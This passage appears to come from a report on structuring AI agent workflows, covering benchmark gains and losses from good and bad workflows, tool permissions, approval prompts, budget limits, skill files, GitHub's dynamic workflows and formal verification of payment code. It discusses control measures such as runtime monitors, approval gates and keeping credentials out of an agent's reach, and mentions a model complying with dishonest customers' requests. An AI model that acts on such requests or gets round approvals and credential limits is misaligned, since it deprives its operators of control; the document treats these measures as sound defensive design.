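| AutomationBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% |
| AutomationBench | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | 80.3% | 65.6% |
| AIME 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | 16.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
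| WebShop | Qwen3.5-4B | 20.8% | 35.8% | 15.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 40.8% | 17.2% |

Results on AutomationBench and WebShop don't clearly show that stronger models gain less from a good workflow. On AutomationBench, the model with the best score on its own gained the fewest points (5.9) and the weakest gained the most (16.8), but the best model already scored 74% and so had less room to improve. As a share of the points each model was missing, the gains were 31% for GLM, 45% for DeepSeek and 23% for Gemini, with no clear trend. On WebShop, the gains did not fall steadily as model size increased.

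The bad workflows are more worrying. They lowered the scores of all three larger models on each of four kinds of task, including a 43-point drop for Gemini on mathematics. Among the Qwen models, the damage grew with model size on both benchmarks. A stronger model starts from a higher score, so its score can fall further, and it may also follow bad instructions more faithfully. An outdated workflow probably does less damage than one designed to mislead, but the model couldn't depart from it if software enforced it.

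Good workflows helped in eight of those 12 combinations, made no difference in three and did harm in one. Judging by the percentages, each benchmark had 30 tasks, and three of the eight improvements were gains of only one task.

Other studies are inconclusive. In *StructureClaw* (2026), a specialised workflow for structural engineering improved the results of all nine model configurations tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best score without it. The workflow changed several things at once, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found that letting a model work in a loop with tools, rather than only chat, added 65 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 52 for one with 9 billion and 24 for one with 27 billion. Models with 2 billion parameters gained little because they couldn't call tools reliably.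 Benefits may well be greatest for models of middling ability, but this experiment tested access to tools, not a fixed workflow.

The Lean4Agent results show no clear trend either, since the bug-fixing gap was largest for a fairly small model but not for the smallest.

An average score may also be the wrong measure for the shop. Agent-C's monitor added little for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary customers, but it stopped the model from complying with dishonest customers' requests. A better model may comply less often, but the shop would have to test each new model to find out.

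### Fixing the limits and leaving the route open

A specification can leave the plan to the model and still fix which tools it has, which actions need approval and what it must deliver. Anthropic advises developers to let Claude make more of its own decisions, but it still recommends dedicated tools for risky actions. If an agent does everything through a general command line, the runtime receives only a string of text for each action. A dedicated tool has named arguments, so the runtime can check each call, hold it for approval or record it. Anthropic suggests giving an action its own tool if it is hard to undo.

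GitHub Agentic Workflows takes this approach. It became generally available on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. A developer writes a Markdown file with a YAML header, and GitHub's software compiles it into a standard workflow for its automation service. In an example from GitHub, an agent writes a daily report on a software project. The header lets the agent read the project's files and discussions, and permits only one output, a new entry in the project's issue list. The task is written in plain English below the header.

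The shop could describe its kettle investigation the same way, again in an invented notation:

```yaml
---
tools:
  query_orders: {access: read_only}
  read_complaints: {access: read_only}
  web_search: {}
  email_supplier: {approval_required: true}
budget_usd: 50
output:
  report: {every_figure_cites: query_id}
---
Find out why kettle returns doubled this spring.
```

The file contains no steps, so the agent can start with the courier or the product photo and change course at any time. It can't alter an order, email a supplier without approval or spend more than $50, but it can still reach the wrong conclusion from correct figures.

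The refund agent can work the same way. As the earlier experiments suggested, the model can decide how to run the conversation, while the payment tool checks the lookup, the amount and the approval.

Limits also need a mechanism to enforce them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) explains that GitHub's agents have read-only access by default and that separate jobs make any changes. This protection doesn't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a developer grants directly.

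Some limits also go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place that held passwords for other services. Anthropic moved the passwords out of reach rather than just narrowing their permissions, which would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much harm with narrow ones. Likewise, the shop's agent shouldn't be able to read the password to the payment account, even if the shop expects the agent to do little with it.

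### Skill files and dynamic workflows

In 2026, developers are moving both toward and away from explicit workflows. Many write skills, which are files of natural-language instructions for particular kinds of task. Each file begins with a short description. The runtime shows the model only these descriptions, and the model opens the full file when a task seems to call for it. This saves space in the prompt, but it also lets the model decide whether to read a procedure at all, such as the one for refunds. Wang and colleagues, who built AgentSPEX, object that skills leave control flow to the model and make runs harder to reproduce.

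Since June 2026, Holloran's agent has done most of the maintenance on nine software projects. Five times a day, it follows the Markdown file without supervision, reading reported problems and proposed changes and handing each task to another agent.

GitHub moved the other way on October 1, 2026, when it released a public preview of dynamic workflows (*Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app*, 2026). A dynamic workflow is a program that specifies the steps, when to involve agents and how to use their results. The agents do the parts that need judgement. In one of GitHub's examples, code collects unanswered comments on finished changes and asks two models whether each comment still matters. It reports a comment only if both agree that it does.

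Sizikov had Copilot turn the Markdown support procedure into such a program, then tested it on a message from a Spanish-speaking customer whose order had arrived broken. One agent translates the message, a second classifies its mood, and the program picks a third to reply. The program includes this line:

```js
const sentiment = analysis?.sentiment ?? "Neutral";
```

If the second agent fails to return a result, the message counts as neutral, so a furious customer gets the agent meant for general information. That may be acceptable, but somebody should decide whether it is, and a reviewer can see the choice in the program. Someone writing a prompt might never have considered the case.

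Only part of this is declarative by the test used in this report. One file lists as data the phases, the expected formats and the agent for each mood. A second file sets the order of steps in ordinary JavaScript, so a checker would have to extract that order from the code, as with LangGraph.

Developers can choose between the two approaches for each task. GitHub recommends conventional automation for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for tasks that require interpretation. In the same month as dynamic workflows, GitHub (2026) also released projects in which the user describes a goal and Copilot runs as many agents as it needs.

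### Who writes the program, and who reads it first?

Users can write a dynamic workflow themselves or have Copilot write it. Copilot normally keeps a new workflow with the current session, but a user can ask it to move the files into the project's shared repository, where colleagues can review them like any other code. GitHub's announcement describes checkpoints where a run can pause for review, but doesn't mention any approval of the program before it starts. From the command line, Copilot shows no permission prompts during a workflow, so the user must allow the necessary tools in advance. Sizikov's command allows all tools.

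In Claude Code, Claude writes the workflow script. Depending on the user's permission settings, the terminal then shows an approval prompt with the planned phases, and the user can read the full script before approving it. Users can turn off this prompt for workflows they have saved, but not for a script Claude has just written. When Claude Code runs unattended, it never shows the prompt, and whether the workflow may start depends on general permission rules.

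People can review these programs before they run, but the tools don't always require it. The safest arrangement for the shop would be to review one version, store it, and let the live agent run only that version. If Copilot wrote a new program for every customer, each run would follow a fixed order, but that order could differ between customers.

### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

The running cost of structure depends mostly on whether it adds model calls. Anthropic's system of planner, builder and tester cost over 20 times as much as a single agent when both built a video-game editor with Opus 4.5, though the single agent's games didn't work. The later music program took about four hours and $124. That would be far too much to spend on a $64 refund, but a test such as `amount > 100` needs no model call and costs almost nothing.

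Models are also making formal checks less work to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. If this continues, the work of writing proofs will no longer be a good reason to leave a payment tool unverified.

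Somebody still has to choose what to prove. One new result is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error if they run in a single thread and their input stays below a set size. This is precise and useful, but it doesn't help someone whose program has several threads. Models can draft such requirements too, with the risk of translation errors described earlier. Claude could probably prove that the shop's payment code never pays more than $100 without approval, but the shop has to decide whether two $75 refunds on the same order should count as one.
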